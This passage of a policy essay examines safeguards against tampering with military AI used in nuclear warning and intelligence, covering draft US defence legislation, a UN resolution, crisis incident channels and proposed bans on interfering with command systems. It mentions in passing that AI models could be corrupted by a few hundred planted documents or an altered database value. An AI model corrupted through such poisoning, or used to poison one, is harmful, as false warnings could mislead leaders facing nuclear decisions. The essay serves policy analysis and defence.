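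Much depends on how strictly the Pentagon writes that framework. The law requires it to weigh the security benefits against how much the framework would slow AI down, and Basumallik and colleagues doubt that it will favor caution, because the January 2026 memorandum put speed first. A June 2026 presidential memorandum also favored speed, ordering a review of procurement rules within 120 days so that the most advanced models could be brought in rapidly.

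Another provision, section 1533, requires a standard method for assessing the military's AI models. The method is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a program that helped a small staff prepare nuclear options for the president might not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues argue more generally that some of the most consequential systems may have very few users. The Pentagon could still assess such a program, but the act does not clearly require it to.

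The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for 2027 that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Like the earlier pledges, the prohibition would not cover the use of AI in warning and intelligence.

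Less prominent parts of the drafts would do more against tampering. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the Senate text would create a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House version would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Either could have recorded the episode with the Chinese ship and prompted someone to check whether planted documents had contributed. The Senate bill also has sections titled "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs" and "Artificial intelligence functional bill of materials" (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Requiring AI reports to show their sources and suppliers to list what went into a model would make tampering easier to trace.

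None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, but eight days earlier the Senate had failed to get enough votes to begin debate on its own bill. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final version, and called its future uncertain.

### The United Nations vote

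The widest international statement is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. The assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and oversight, and to state this in published policies.

The resolution covers more than the Biden-Xi statement, since command, control and communications include the systems that deliver warnings. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against this one. A state could also comply in full and still be deceived, because human oversight is little help if the information the overseer sees is false.

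### Channels for reporting incidents

A state that suspects tampering can ask its rival what is happening. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to this in a 1971 treaty on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which remains in force between the United States and Russia. Each must notify the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities", when either could create a risk of nuclear war. This wording fits a corrupted AI model as well as it fits jamming, which is probably what the negotiators had in mind.

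China is not a party to that treaty. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments use different names for the dialogue, and they expected to talk again by November. The channel may not be a nuclear one, and its usefulness here will depend on whether the officials who answer it can quickly reach those who run the missile forces.

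Such a channel could help most when neither government is responsible. If a criminal group or a third country had corrupted a system, or the AI had failed, one side could explain why its bombers had suddenly dispersed and the other could confirm that it had not launched anything. RAND also recommends communication channels with adversaries, along with clear red lines and planned responses.

A direct link between governments would help much less if the other government had done the tampering, because that government would deny both the attack and the tampering, and an innocent government would say the same. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a message link between them to cover cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in 2016 to complain about Russian interference in the American election, but Russia did not admit to interfering.

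A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning might not have time to get an answer through an incident channel, or a reason to believe it. An attacker able to fake a warning might also try to block or imitate the channel, so it needs authentication and a route separate from the warning network. Incident channels are better suited to intelligence that develops more slowly, where a doubtful report may leave hours or days for questions.

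### A ban on interference

Some specialists want nuclear-armed states to promise to stay out of one another's command systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued for such an understanding in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014). States have a strong shared interest in it, since tampering that fakes or hides an attack could also bring disaster on the state responsible.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. Several treaties between Washington and Moscow have barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other uses to check compliance. One of them, New START, limited long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026. These clauses protected verification rather than warning of an attack, though some of the same equipment can serve both purposes.

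Checking compliance would be much harder for software than for nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that closely resembled it. AI has no equivalent measurement, and current methods of examining a model's internals do not give results that all experts would accept.

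Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a possible starting point in which states agree on what to share for inspection, such as model weights, code, training data and logs, and monitor the computing power used for military AI. Monitoring computing power might reveal a large training project, but it would not reveal tampering, which may take only a few hundred documents or one altered number in a database. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its warning software, because the rival would learn how to deceive it.

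The victim of a breach of a ban on such tampering would have to discover it and then show that a rival was responsible, probably by revealing how it had found out, which would help the next intruder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's AI systems suffer 200 unexplained malfunctions and one act of sabotage in a year. If investigators recognise sabotage 90 per cent of the time but also blame a rival for 5 per cent of the malfunctions, they would make ten false accusations and about one true one. A ban might then cause more disputes than it prevented, unless both sides agreed to treat an accusation as the start of an inquiry.

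The parties would also have to decide whether to ban spying. Intelligence agencies would be more willing to accept a ban only on tampering, because they could keep their access. But defenders who found an intruder could not tell whether it was there to spy or to sabotage. A ban on all intrusion would be clearer, but it would remove a source of reassurance, since a state that can see its rival's forces standing down has less reason to fear an attack. Governments have spied on each other's nuclear forces for as long as those forces have existed, and few would believe a promise to stop.

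Entanglement makes it hard to say which systems the ban protects. American infrared satellites watch for nuclear attack, but in January 2020 they also helped warn American troops in Iraq of incoming Iranian missiles. A country at war with the United States would therefore have a conventional military reason to interfere with them. If the ban covered those satellites, that country would have to leave alone a system that was helping American forces fight. If the ban excluded them, interference with a major part of nuclear warning would stay legal.

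Two states could try to settle which systems are protected by exchanging lists of them. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities every January under a 1988 agreement not to attack them, and have continued to do so through several crises. Those facilities are mostly large, fixed sites, whereas a list of servers, data links and software suppliers would change often and show an enemy where to look. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would make a short list possible, but it would be slow and expensive, and most of the US nuclear command, control and communications system serves both.

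States could instead make a narrower promise never to falsify a missile warning. They would not have to reveal a list or give up spying, and almost no government would want to defend the prohibited act. Nobody could verify it in advance. It might matter most inside each government, where a lawyer or senior officer could cite it to refuse a proposed operation.

Neither version would cover the commercial models, public websites and shared datasets that contribute to intelligence assessments. A state that published false reports about movements at a missile base would not have interfered with anyone's command system, even if the reports reached a leader judging whether an attack was coming.
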